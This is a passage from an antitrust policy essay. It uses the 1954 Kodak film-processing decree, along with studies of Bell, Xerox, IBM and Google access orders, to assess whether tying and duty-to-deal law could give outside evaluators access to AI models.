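In a 1956 case, the Supreme Court counted other wrapping materials as competitors of du Pont's cellophane because buyers switched between them. Critics pointed out that buyers might have been switching only because cellophane was overpriced. Lawyers call overlooking this possibility the Cellophane fallacy.

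Telesca and the appeals court answered that foreign film, unlike wax paper, really was as good as the product it competed with. But if shoppers had thought the brands interchangeable, Kodak would have lost far more than a tenth of its sales after a 5 percent price increase. The appeals court also doubted that the formula applied, because the formula assumes that a product differs from its rivals. But pricing depends on whether customers see a difference, and half of them would buy only Kodak.

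The court's better argument was that a film maker charging only marginal cost would never recover its fixed costs, such as research and factories. Hausman testified that Kodak spent 8 or 9 percent of its revenue on research and that film plants cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A film maker could therefore need a large margin just to stay in business.

In their reply brief, Bingaman and colleagues pointed out that Kodak sold 367 million rolls in the United States in 1992, so even a large investment might add little to the cost of each roll. A $500 million plant that made that many rolls a year for ten years would add about 14 cents a roll, before interest. Kodak could have settled the question by disclosing its profit margins. It refused, and Telesca upheld the refusal even though Kodak had the burden of proof.

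The government had the stronger argument about what the elasticity implied. Its estimate of the margin was less secure, because Hausman's figure came from one type of film sold in food stores in five cities. A high margin over marginal cost also does not prove excessive profit. Even so, an elasticity of 2 was poor evidence that Kodak lacked market power.

Telesca had another reason for ending the ban, which did not depend on the elasticity. He thought photofinishing had become so easy to enter that competitors would soon reappear if Kodak drove them out. This is persuasive about the risk of Qualex raising its prices, but less so about Kodak selling film and processing together, because a $40,000 machine is no use to a shop whose customers have already paid Kodak for processing.

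### How much the decree caused

In 1994, neither side had reason to doubt that the decree had worked. Kodak wanted the court to find that it had succeeded and could end, and the government wanted to show that it was worth keeping. Judge Telesca went further than either side needed and credited the decree with creating the minilab industry. This is hard to believe, because the first minilab arrived more than twenty years after the decree and none of the decree's terms concerned such a machine. The ban on selling film and processing together may have helped minilabs by leaving customers free to choose a processor, but the technology would probably have come anyway.

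Simpler chemistry must explain some of the earlier change. Jeakins (1955), in the British trade column *A Film Technician's Notebook*, reported a correspondent's doubts that outside laboratories could process Kodachrome, which took around twenty baths, more cheaply than Kodak. He thought Kodacolor more promising. Patents were also running out. Photomemorabilia's *Ilford Colour Films, 1948-1968*, which reproduces notes from a British government report, says that the Kodak patents that had complicated the British company Ilford's slide film had expired by 1962.

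The growth of color photography made room for newcomers, but it cannot be the whole explanation. If color's share of film sales grew fivefold and Kodak's share of the processing fell from nearly all to under 5 percent, then Kodak was processing less color film in 1968 than in 1954, unless total film sales had at least quadrupled. This rough calculation assumes that Kodak's share of color film sales stayed about the same.

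The best evidence that the decree mattered is that no laboratory accepted the processing license Kodak offered before it. Jeakins reports that in about the middle of 1953, Kodak announced it would sell 20-exposure rolls of Kodachrome without processing and license outside laboratories to process them. Eight years after that offer, about twenty laboratories held licenses.

Unlike that offer, the decree banned the prepaid package altogether, covered every size and type of Kodak's color film, and came with manuals and advisers. Dynacolor's history suggests that the first two differences mattered a great deal. The company was already working on a Kodachrome-type process, so it needed less teaching than most, yet it committed its capital to processing Kodak's film only after the decree. It may not have been ready in 1953, but this one firm's behavior fits the government's emphasis on the package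 better than Telesca's emphasis on know-how.

Britain offers a rough comparison, because Kodak sold the same kinds of film there but was not bound by the American decree. Britain's Monopolies Commission investigated in 1966, and the trade minister summarized its findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1966). The Commission concluded that Kodak's profits on color film were too high, and it criticized a number of firms for requiring that certain films be sold with processing included. Twelve years after the American settlement, some films in Britain were therefore still routinely sold that way.

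Other British film was opening to independent processors without any legal order. Ilford processed its new print film, Ilfocolor, itself from 1960 to 1962 while it gained experience. It then allowed a few selected photofinishers to process the film, and in 1963 it offered all photofinishers ready-mixed chemicals and technical help. Ilford was trying to win customers from Kodak, which gave it a reason to make its film easy to process that a dominant company would not have had. But it kept including processing in the price of its slide film. The American decree may therefore have mattered most for slide film and for a seller that gained little by allowing independent processing.

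Britain's remedy was gentler than America's. Under a voluntary agreement that August, recorded in Hansard, Kodak cut its prices to retailers by an average of 12.5 percent. From 1967, suppliers would let retailers offer customers slide film with or without processing, and would "consider" requests for technical help from independents. The agreement allowed the optional packages that America banned, and it did not promise manuals or visits. After a 1984 review, officials released Kodak from a limit on its profits and a promise on retail prices but kept the undertakings on packages and technical help, according to Hansard (1984).

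According to Talbert's *Kodak Colour Negative Film and Colour Print Making Materials & Processes*, Kodak's British laboratories processed Kodachrome until 1985, when the company moved the work to France. This is weak evidence that the gentler British remedy achieved less, because Kodak also kept processing Kodachrome in America, alongside its licensees. A fair comparison would need the independents' share of British slide processing before and after 1967. It would also have to account for differences in import duties and retailing between the two countries, and for the possibility that British laboratories learned from American ones what was in Kodak's manuals.

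Nobody can say how much of the change the decree caused, because there was only one decree and no comparable industry without one. The record does rule out some pessimistic predictions. Independents entered the business and learned even the hardest process, and Kodak survived the loss of the work, with two-thirds of American film sales forty years later. The record is much less useful for deciding which clauses a new law should copy, because the decree introduced the ban on selling film and processing together, the licenses, the training and the threat to Kodak's plants all at once.

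## What studies of other access and licensing orders found

The Kodak settlement alone cannot show whether Kodak's rivals did unusually well. Other orders have left better evidence, mainly because economists can count patents, which are dated public records. Scherer and Watal (2014) report in *Competition Policy and Intellectual Property* that more than 100 American antitrust actions led to compulsory licensing decrees between 1941 and early 1959, covering an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 patents. Most were settlements, like Kodak's. A Senate report listed 107 such decrees, only 13 of them from fully litigated cases.

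### Bell's patents without Bell's customers

One of the best-measured orders came in January 1956, thirteen months after Kodak's. It settled a 1949 suit against the Bell System, the telephone monopoly run by AT&T. The Bell companies that provided telephone service bought all their equipment from Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer, which made over 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment. The government had wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three companies. Instead, Bell agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

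Barnes, who negotiated the Kodak decree, expected little from licensing Bell's patents. In May 1954, two months before his department showed Kodak its complaint, he called the idea "only good window dressing" because Western Electric was too far ahead for competitors to catch up. He later defended the settlement by arguing that confining Bell to a regulated business was enough. Showalter and Edelson (2025) write in *Captured Innovation* that the department's leaders moved to settle while the head of the antitrust division was out of town, and that none of the staff on the case supported leaving Western Electric with AT&T.

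To find out what the licenses achieved, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted patent citations. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it, even if the license is free, so citations by other companies give a rough count of later inventions. The economists took 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949. They compared them with 70,180 other patents from the same years and the same technical classes that other inventors had cited equally often up to 1949. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954 and then separated, once Bell had offered to license its patents. The estimated effect is:

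(change in citations to Bell patents) − (change in citations to matched patents)

Without the decree, the average Bell patent would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. The decree added 0.020, an increase of 17 percent. That is about one extra citation for every eight patents over six years.

General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had access to Bell's patents under earlier agreements, and their citations to those patents did not rise, so a general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the increase among other companies and inventors. About 70 percent of the increase came from small newcomers, defined as inventors and companies that had fewer than ten patents and had filed their first less than ten years earlier. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else.

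Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, although 42 percent of the licensed patents were mainly useful there. Bell's operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so a competitor could use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version of the study they published in 2020, which found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside the industry that the government had sued over.

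Kodak's competitors got both licenses and a chance to compete for customers. Bell's experience suggests that the licenses alone would have helped them much less. Consistent with this, no laboratory accepted Kodak's 1953 offer to license Kodachrome processing. Outside evaluators of AI could end up in the same position as the telephone makers. A legal right to test a model may change little if the developer is the only customer for their work and decides whether to hire them and whether to act on what they find.

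Citations also measure whether somebody used an invention, which would not be the goal of an AI access law. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a count of outside evaluations, which could rise even if none of them were accurate or independent.

Bell also seems to have taken advantage of the decree's cut-off date. Patents published after January 24, 1956 could earn royalties, and from early 1955 Bell's applications took longer than other companies' to reach publication. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell was delaying them. An access law that covered only models released after a certain date would similarly give developers a reason to release models before that date.

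### What a license leaves out

Compulsory licensing has sometimes worked in the industry it targeted. Xerox had about 95 percent of the American market for plain-paper copiers in 1972 and refused to license its patents to competitors. In 1975 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to license them for royalties of no more than 1.5 percent of a licensee's revenue.

Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, compared narrow technical classes by how many of their patents Xerox had to license. Other firms filed about 160 more patent applications a year as a result, an increase of around 1.4 percent in the relevant technologies. The increase was small, but it came from Xerox's actual and potential competitors. Mamrak attributes the difference from Bell to the kind of barrier competitors faced. Patents were the main barrier in copiers, and licensing removed it, whereas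 Bell still controlled the purchase of telephone equipment after it had lost control of its patents.

Licensing helped newcomers in the Bell case, but in the Xerox case it helped experienced companies. Nearly all the additional copier patents went to established Japanese firms with experience in the field. American firms showed little or no increase, and small Japanese firms and start-ups did not benefit. Given these mixed results, a right of access to AI models may not produce many new evaluators and may mostly help organizations that already know how to test them.

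During the First World War, the United States confiscated patents owned by citizens and companies of enemy countries, and from 1919 it licensed 727 chemical patents to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided nearly 130,000 chemical patents into 7,248 technical categories and compared the 336 that contained a licensed patent with the rest. American inventors patented about 20 percent more in the licensed categories. French inventors, who could not use the licenses, showed no such increase.

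American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena's additional tests suggest that this did not inflate the result. A narrower comparison, limited to the patents' primary categories, shows an increase of only 8 percent, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Even so, each additional license was still associated with more patents.

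The strongest effects appeared six to nine years after most of the licenses. The American firms had permission to make German chemicals but often did not know how. The German company BASF had omitted critical information from its patent application for making ammonia, and American firms needed almost a decade to replicate the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent. Firms also learned more from doing the work themselves than from other firms' efforts. Du Pont's own licenses raised its patenting about four times as much as licenses granted to other firms did.

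Photofinishers seem to have learned faster than American chemical firms, if Donald Becker was right that competitors began catching up with Kodak within two to three years. Part of the reason may be that Kodak also had to teach its competitors, while the chemical licenses gave American firms only the right to use the patents. But developing film is a smaller task than building a chemical industry, and one man's memory is not comparable to a patent count. Du Pont separately obtained a British company's secrets for making synthetic indigo, including knowledge from a confiscated German plant, but the information was incomplete and Du Pont struggled with the process for several years. In the Bell study, the effect was smaller for foreign companies, which could use Bell's patents for free but received no technical assistance. This may be further evidence that technical help matters.

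This is a reason to require AI developers to give evaluators documentation and help from their engineers as well as access to the model. An evaluator who receives a model's weights without working instructions may be more like the chemist with the German patent than a photofinisher with a Kodak adviser in the plant.

### Did the owners stop inventing?

Soon after the Bell decree and a similar one covering IBM's patents, the Wall Street Journal warned that the government's philosophy "strikes at incentive". A company that must share its inventions may spend less on making them. Nine Harvard Business School students asked companies whether this was happening, and the economist F. M. Scherer and his co-authors published the results in 1958. They found that compulsory licensing had very little effect on research spending.

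Later studies tested the same worry in other ways. Scherer compared research budgets in 1977. A 2015 study by Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser, which a Cato Institute research brief summarizes, examined the German inventors whose American patents had been confiscated.

| Owners of the licensed patents | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | Bell's citations of its own patents | 0.006 fewer per patent a year |
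| Xerox | Xerox's patent applications | 16 to 30 fewer a year |
| German chemical inventors | New German patents in the licensed fields | 28 percent more |
| Companies under American decrees | Research spending relative to sales | Higher than at rivals without decrees |

Bell's loss was less than a third of other companies' gain, and Xerox's loss was far smaller than its rivals' gain. None of these results supports the Journal's fear, but each has a weakness. Regulators set Bell's prices to give it a return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. The Germans lost only their American patents in the confiscations and kept their protection at home. Some of the new German patents were also of low quality and probably strategic, although the number of high-quality patents still rose by 17 percent.

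Patent counts can also understate research. According to Scherer and Watal, companies under decrees patented less, especially manufacturing processes they could keep secret. Xerox's decline in patenting may therefore reflect more secrecy rather than less research. The company intensified its work on new products after the decree, when its chief executive admitted that competitors had "outwitted" it in major parts of the market. An AI developer that had to show outsiders its internal safety documents might similarly continue the work but write less of it down.

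Pharmaceuticals are the main exception. In a British survey, companies said worldwide compulsory licensing would lead them to cut research by 8 percent on average, but drug companies said 64 percent. Scherer and Watal explain that a head start protects most manufacturers, because competitors need time and money to copy a product. A drug company spends hundreds of millions of dollars proving a molecule is safe and effective, and a competitor can then copy it for a few million.

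Like a drug, a frontier model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy for anyone who obtains the weights. But all of these studies concern orders that let competitors use an invention in their own products, whereas an evaluator only needs permission to examine a model. Unless the weights leak, requiring developers to admit evaluators should therefore weaken the incentive to innovate less than compulsory licensing does. A damaging test report could still reduce a developer's sales, but that would mainly discourage developers from making models that test badly.

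### IBM prices its software separately

IBM changed its business under threat of a case it never lost. In the 1960s it sold computers, software, training and support together at a single price, and it came to hold over 80 percent of the American mainframe market. A company selling software to IBM's customers had much the same problem as an independent photofinisher, because those customers had already paid IBM for software.

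IBM's lawyers concluded that its practice of bundling software and services with its computers would not survive in court. In late 1968 the company announced that it would price software and services separately, hoping to avoid an antitrust suit. The Justice Department sued anyway in 1969. It eventually dropped the case, which many scholars came to regard as an embarrassment for the government.

Showalter and Edelson defend the enforcement effort, arguing that the threat of it created the software industry. They make a good case that antitrust pressure caused IBM to price software separately from hardware. The lawyers' advice and the timing both support this, and private suits through the 1970s gave IBM a reason to keep the prices separate.

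It is less clear that separate pricing created the industry. Showalter and Edelson write that, to their knowledge, the country had no independent software companies when IBM made its announcement, and that by 1980 it had more than 6,000, with packaged software sales of over $2.7 billion. The starting figure of zero must be wrong, because their own article mentions Applied Data Research, which received a software patent in 1968 and sued IBM the following year.

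Showalter and Edelson also describe changes besides the lawsuits that would have helped independent software companies. IBM's System/360 computers, introduced in 1964, could run the same programs on small and large machines, which gave a software company many potential customers for one product. Programs were also becoming so complex that engineers had begun dividing them into modules with defined connections. The software industry would probably have grown without the lawsuits, though perhaps later and more on IBM's terms. Showalter and Edelson have no comparison group like the matched patents in the Bell study, so their before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of the lawsuits from the effects of these other changes.

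The change in pricing did help other companies build compatible products, because IBM had to document how its products connected in order to sell them separately. European regulators later made such disclosure a duty. In 1984 IBM promised the European Commission that it would release the connection details of new System/370 computers within 120 days of introducing them. Scherer and Watal report that one maker of compatible memory devices called the disclosures "absolutely essential", while another company thought they added little.

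Microsoft's case shows that a company can comply badly with a duty to disclose. In 2004 the European Commission required it to give competitors the information they needed to make their servers work smoothly with Windows. The Commission's technical consultants found the disclosures insufficient, and fines began to accrue at 2 million euros a day. Microsoft had wanted a royalty of 5.95 percent for the information and settled for 0.4 percent. Without these consultants, the Commission would have had trouble telling whether the documentation was good enough. A regulator overseeing access to AI models would have the same difficulty, because developers know much more than anyone else about what a useful disclosure would contain.

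### A court orders Google to share search data

Unlike Kodak and Bell, Google fought its case. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying billions of dollars to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. The agreements covered about half of American searches. They also deprived competitors of data, since search engines use records of what people type and click to improve their results.

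Mehta (2025) set out the remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* in September 2025. Google must give "Qualified Competitors" some of its search index and some data on how users interact with its results, but no advertising data. It must also supply them with search results and text ads while they develop their own technology, largely on ordinary commercial terms. This resembles Kodak's duty to provide both know-how and materials. But Kodak had to license any applicant, while Google has to deal only with companies that qualify, and Mehta narrowed the data Google must share to fit what it had done wrong.

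A technical committee will help the government and the court implement and enforce the judgment. The judgment lasts six years, less time than American chemists needed to get the full benefit of their licenses. Search companies may learn faster because they already run similar systems, but an order can expire before its beneficiaries are ready to compete. The Kodak decree addressed this risk by testing for competition after seven years, and Kodak could lose plants depending on the result.

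Mehta refused several stronger remedies. He would not make Google sell its Chrome browser, because Google had not used Chrome to impose any illegal restraint and he thought a remedy should reflect how strongly the illegal conduct had contributed to the monopoly. He rejected a contingent sale of Android, the closest equivalent to the threatened sale of Kodak's plants, for the same reason. He also rejected bans on retaliation and circumvention as too vague. The Kodak decree's ban on tying film sales to processing was worded almost as broadly.

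Both of these Kodak terms might therefore be hard to obtain from a court today if the company objected, although Mehta's decision depended on the facts about Google. A legislature, however, can impose duties on AI developers without proof that they broke the law.

Mehta's ruling bars Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, a rule meant to stop its power in search from carrying over into generative AI. This protects companies that compete with Google for users, as do the other remedies, but none of the remedies he listed gives outsiders a right to test the models behind the app.

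## Whether AI evaluation fits the law and economics of tying

Kodak accepted the 1954 decree after the government had shown it a finished Sherman Act complaint. To get similar terms from an AI developer, a government would need a similarly credible threat. The obvious charge would be tying, on the theory that developers sell their models only together with their own safety testing. That charge fit Kodak's film much better than it fits AI. AI users do not knowingly buy evaluations, and the main obstacle for outside evaluators is lack of access to the model.

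### What a plaintiff has to show

The leading tying case is *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984. East Jefferson Hospital had turned away anesthesiologist Edwin Hyde in 1977 because it gave all its anesthesia work to one firm, Roux & Associates. Hyde sued, and lower courts disagreed about whether the hospital was illegally tying anesthesia to the use of its operating rooms. He lost in the Supreme Court, but five of the nine justices kept the rule that some ties are illegal "per se", meaning without a full inquiry into their effects. The table lists what a plaintiff must show for that rule to apply and applies those requirements to the hospital and to Kodak, although no court ever ruled on Kodak's film package.

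| What the plaintiff must show | East Jefferson Hospital | Kodak's color film in 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate products | Yes. Surgeons and patients often asked for a particular anesthesiologist | Yes. Independents already processed black-and-white film |
| Buyers cannot get the first without the second | Yes | Yes |
| Market power in the first product | No. Seventy percent of local patients went to other hospitals | Yes. Kodak had over 90 percent of color film sales |
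| Substantial business closed to other sellers of the second | Hyde did not show it | Yes. Kodak processed nearly all its own film |

Tying law was stricter when Kodak settled in 1954. In 1949 the Supreme Court had written that ties serve "hardly any purpose beyond the suppression of competition". By 1984 four justices wanted to drop the per se label and weigh each tie's harms against its benefits. Courts may be more lenient still with software. *Antitrust's High-Tech Exceptionalism*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, criticizes a 2001 ruling in which an appeals court declined to apply the Supreme Court's precedent to Microsoft's integration of its products.

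Economists had given the justices reasons for doubt. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four, pointed out that a company with a monopoly on flour cannot normally earn more by making its customers buy sugar too. Suppose, with invented figures, that photographers will pay at most $5 for a roll of film and the finished pictures. The film costs Kodak 50 cents to make, and anybody can process it for $1.50. If independent labs process it at cost, Kodak can charge $3.50 for the film and earn $3. If Kodak sells film and processing together for $5, it spends $2 and again earns $3.

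A tie can still be profitable if it protects the original monopoly, because a newcomer then has to enter two markets at once. In 1954 a new maker of color film could not use Kodak's laboratories and would have found few others, so it would probably have had to build its own. This barrier to entry may explain the harm from Kodak's tie better than any extra profit on processing.

An AI developer has a different reason to keep testing in-house, which is to control what outsiders learn. Its testers report to the company, and the company decides what to publish. The developer does not sell evaluations to its users, and a rival developer can test its own models, so the usual economic theories of tying do not describe this advantage.

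### Do developers sell evaluation?

One argument for treating evaluation as a separate product from the model is that organizations such as METR and Apollo Research already supply it, and developers pay outside specialists for some of it. The two could be separate products even though a test is useless without a model to run it on, because the U.S. Supreme Court has looked at whether buyers want the products separately. The Court has also condemned ties between machines and the salt or punch cards used in them.

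It also would not matter much that ordinary users do not choose evaluators. In the hospital case, the lower court noted that the surgeon normally picks the anesthesiologist. Similarly, a bank that buys AI for its staff, or the bank's insurer, could choose the evaluator. The price of the model presumably also has to cover the developer's testing, just as the price of Kodak's film covered processing, so customers pay for the developer's evaluation even if they would prefer someone else's.

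Yet users get no bill for testing and do not shop for it. A car buyer likewise pays for crash tests without thinking of them as a second purchase. Kodak's customers had to get their film developed somewhere, but someone can use an AI model for years without reading an evaluation of it. The Court required enough separate demand for the second product to make selling it on its own efficient. It also reasoned that if a seller forces buyers to take something they would not have bought from anyone, other sellers have lost no business.

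This objection is probably decisive for ordinary subscribers but weaker for a bank, which might well pay for an independent assessment. But the bank can already hire a tester to question the model through the bank's account, within the developer's terms of service. It cannot buy deeper access, and tying law does not help it do so. The Court explained in a footnote that a grocer who carries four brands of cookies has no duty to stock a fifth.

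An AI developer is a major buyer of evaluations, and when it tests its own models, it is producing an evaluation instead of buying one. If it gave all its outside work to one firm, a court would treat the contract as exclusive dealing, which is legal unless it closes off too much of the market. In Jefferson Parish, the Supreme Court similarly distinguished the hospital's contract with Roux, an anesthesiology firm, from the hospital's sales to patients. Several developers and governments commission AI evaluations, so one developer's contract would be unlikely to shut other evaluators out of the market.

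Outside AI evaluators also lose work for a different reason than independent photofinishers did. A photographer could mail an exposed roll to anyone, but had already paid Kodak for processing. An AI user never holds the model and so cannot send it to an evaluator. Suppose 10 cents of a $20 subscription pays for safety testing, and a court orders the developer to refund it to anyone who prefers an outside evaluator. The evaluator still could not test the version without safeguards. Separating the prices, which greatly helped photofinishers, would therefore do almost nothing here. The decree's duties to provide manuals, advisers and materials have a much clearer counterpart in AI.

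Paying twice for testing could still discourage a few customers. A bank that has in effect paid for the developer's tests may not want to pay for more, though a second opinion is only useful if somebody is willing to pay for both.

### Ninety percent of film, and three companies at the frontier

Long after 1954, Kodak could still set film prices without worrying about competitors. In *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979), a suit by a competitor in cameras and photofinishing, the Second Circuit reported that Kodak had sold at least 82 percent of the country's film every year since 1952. Kodak's own lawyer told the jury that film makers had not competed on price and that Kodak could largely ignore rival products when it set prices.

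No AI developer is in that position. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the independent model tester Artificial Analysis (November 2026), ranks Google's new model third overall, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

Customers can also choose models whose weights anyone can download. For these models, the obstacle to outside testing is more likely to be money or computing power than permission.

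Prices are also falling fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs are falling will usually cut its prices too. By the formula from the dispute over Kodak's film, a company facing an elasticity of 2 maximizes its profit by charging twice its marginal cost. If the cost of answering a question drops from 10 cents to 1 cent and the elasticity stays the same, the most profitable price drops from 20 cents to 2 cents, even without a competitor. The presence of three companies at the top of the same ranking is better evidence that developers face competition from each other.

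Profits would be another test of market power. From 1968 to 1975, Kodak's earnings on color paper averaged 60 percent of sales while its market share fell from 94 to 67 percent. A developer that kept such margins while losing customers to rivals would look much more like Kodak. Losses would not rule out market power, because a company with high enough fixed costs can lose money and still have power over its prices.

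A plaintiff could try to define the market narrowly. A customer who needs the best model may have only three suppliers, and one of them might hold well over the 30 percent share that was too small in the hospital case. Courts have also inferred market power from a unique product. A developer may briefly have the only model that can do some valuable task, but such a short lead would be a weak basis for a decree lasting years.

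Competition among developers does not guarantee access for evaluators, however. If each developer independently decides to keep outsiders away from its model's internals, customers cannot switch to one that allows access, and the developers have not made an unlawful agreement. Competition would lead developers to grant access only if enough customers were willing to switch to one that did.

### Customers who cannot easily leave

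Kodak lost a later case that looks more promising for evaluators, because it involved a product for which the company had not conceded market power. Kodak also made photocopiers and microfilm equipment, in competition with Xerox, IBM and others. In the mid-1980s it refused to sell spare parts to independent repair firms, or to equipment owners who hired them. Eighteen of these firms sued. *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (Gleklen, 2012) follows the case and its successors. Gleklen had defended Xerox in one of them, so he was not a neutral observer.

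Kodak argued it could not overcharge for repairs, because buyers would choose another brand of copier. In 1992 the Supreme Court refused to accept this without a trial. Owners who had already bought an expensive machine might put up with a higher repair bill, and new buyers might not be able to predict what repairs would cost over the life of the machine.

Kodak could profit from the higher price even if it lost some new buyers. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 owners each spend $1,000 a year on service, and Kodak raises the price to $1,500. If they all stay, Kodak gains $500,000. If the increase deters 50 new buyers who would each have brought in $4,000 of profit, Kodak loses $200,000 and still comes out ahead. A jury later found against Kodak, and an appeals court upheld damages and a ten-year order to sell parts on reasonable terms.

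A company that has built its products around one AI model may be in a similar position. To switch models, it has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and perhaps retrain its staff. It also cannot know how carefully the developer will test next year's version. A developer could therefore plausibly have some power over existing customers even when new ones have plenty of choice.

The argument is strongest when a developer has many captive customers and few new ones. As long as a developer expects most of its future business to come from new customers, exploiting existing ones would be very costly because it would put new ones off. The argument would become stronger if growth slowed as the market matured.

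Later courts also narrowed the ruling. Gleklen recounts that by 2012 defendants had won almost every reported case of this kind. Appeals courts ruled for Digital Equipment, Honeywell and Alcatel because the companies had not changed their policies after customers were locked in. A buyer who knows the restrictions from the start can choose another brand. Courts used similar reasoning to reject claims by Domino's franchisees who had to buy approved pizza supplies and Yale students who had to live on campus. The main exception Gleklen describes involved a copier-leasing company accused of misleading customers into extending their leases.

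This line of cases favors developers that have always kept deeper access to themselves. A customer would have a better claim if a developer had advertised independent testing, used it to win long contracts and then ended the testers' access. Even then, the customer would have to show that evaluation is a service it would buy, as copier owners bought repairs.

### Is there a duty to let evaluators in?

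An evaluator denied access would have to argue that the developer has a duty to deal, a legal obligation to supply or cooperate with others. American antitrust law rarely imposes this duty. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors. Verizon did this badly, and regulators penalized it. A law firm that bought its phone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act and lost.

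Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion kept a few exceptions, including *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, a large ski company ended a voluntary joint lift ticket with a smaller neighbor and refused to sell its own tickets to the neighbor even at full retail price. This suggested that it was willing to lose profits to hurt a competitor. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily and did not sell the separate parts to the public, so its reluctance to sell them at a low regulated price did not show what its motives were.

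Deeper access to an AI model is usually more like access to Verizon's network than like a lift ticket, because developers do not sell the public a model without safeguards and would have to build secure systems to let outsiders use one. A developer that dropped a longstanding evaluator after a critical report would look more like the ski company, but a court would still ask which monopoly the refusal protected.

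Scalia also doubted that judges could manage forced sharing, which he warned requires antitrust courts "to act as central planners" (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency*). Forced sharing may also reduce the incentive to build valuable facilities. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, thought it unclear whether later courts would read *Trinko* as ending all antitrust claims for access. Judge Mehta's order to Google shows that courts can still impose access as a remedy once they have found some other violation.

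*Trinko* may not apply to an evaluator that does not compete with the developer. Kades (2023), in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, argued that its limits on antitrust liability cover only refusals to deal with competitors. He said ordinary antitrust rules apply if a monopolist turns away a customer or deals with companies only if they avoid its rivals. His example was a newspaper that would not sell advertising to businesses that also advertised on a competing radio station. A judge had read *Trinko* more broadly in a suit against Facebook, and Kades was defending the Justice Department's position against that reading.

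If Kades is right, *Trinko* would not apply to METR or a university laboratory, but they would still lack a good claim. Hovenkamp, a legal scholar, describes the usual case as a monopolist refusing rivals a technology they need to compete, but excluding METR does not remove a competitor of OpenAI. An evaluator could argue that a dominant developer was keeping testers out because honest comparisons would send customers elsewhere. That argument is coherent, but it requires a dominant developer and proof that the customers would have moved.

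On Kades's reading, a contract that barred customers from hiring outside testers would be easier to attack, because the developer would be restricting its customers' dealings with third parties. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped letting the other test its models, *Trinko* would apply in full, since the two are direct competitors.

In that case, Verizon's breach of the 1996 law did not count as an antitrust violation, so competitors depended for protection on regulators who could fine the company. An AI access law would likewise need its own penalties and someone to impose them.

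### Testing a product before anyone can buy it

An evaluator who wants to test a model before release faces another precedent, a case that Kodak largely won. In March 1972 Kodak introduced the Pocket Instamatic, a small camera that used the new 110 film format, and a new film called Kodacolor II. Berkey Photo, which also made cameras, needed to know the format in advance to have a competing camera ready. Berkey argued that Kodak had used its film monopoly to get a head start in cameras, and a jury awarded it $15.25 million for lost camera sales.

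The Second Circuit, the New York appeals court that later upheld the end of the 1954 decree, overturned that award. It held that even a monopolist may generally keep new products secret from competitors until release. A company forced to share its inventions early would have less reason to invent. It also could not know in advance what a jury would expect it to disclose, in how much detail, or at what stage of development.

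The concern about incentives is weak when the evaluator makes no models and has signed a confidentiality agreement. Such an evaluator does not take the developer's head start, although waiting for the tests may shorten it. Deciding when a model is ready for testing is harder. A model tested several months before release may differ from the final product, while testing the day before leaves no time to fix anything. A court deciding afterward whether the developer should have called in testers would be guessing, but a statute can set a date and a procedure in advance.

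Limited disclosure was possible even in 1972. Another camera maker, Bell & Howell, had hinted at a lawsuit, so Kodak offered its competitors early information for a fee. Berkey paid $60,000 and got just under two months' notice, which was too little to have a camera ready for the launch.

Photofinishers had more reason to complain than camera makers. Kodacolor II needed a new high-temperature process, and Kodak's laboratories could handle it several weeks before independent ones. Kodak's engineers knew that the machines it planned to sell to independents would let those laboratories do little more than "limp through" the change. The 1954 decree's annual updates had ended about a decade earlier, so the know-how shared under it did not cover the new film. Evaluators who learn to test one model may likewise lack the know-how to test the next one when it works differently.

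The appeals court ordered a new trial on the photofinishing claim because it could not tell whether Kodak had used its power over film or had merely benefited, as any company might, from both making and processing film. It also canceled an order requiring Kodak to offer every photofinisher, for $200 a year, the technical information it gave its own laboratories. The judges thought this order took away legitimate advantages of doing both jobs, in a market Kodak no longer monopolized. An antitrust rule requiring that outside AI evaluators get whatever in-house testers get would probably meet the same objection.

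The opinion also puts Kodak's share of color photofinishing at 96 percent in 1954, 69 percent two years later, 17 percent in 1970 and 10 percent in 1976. These figures are hard to reconcile with the government's later statement that Kodak was processing less than 5 percent of its own film by about 1968. The court's figures date from closer to the events and cover more than one year. If they are right, Kodak may have processed as much color film in 1970 as in 1954, with independents taking most of the growth. But the 27-point drop in the first two years makes it more likely that the decree itself had an effect.

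### When security or quality justifies a tie

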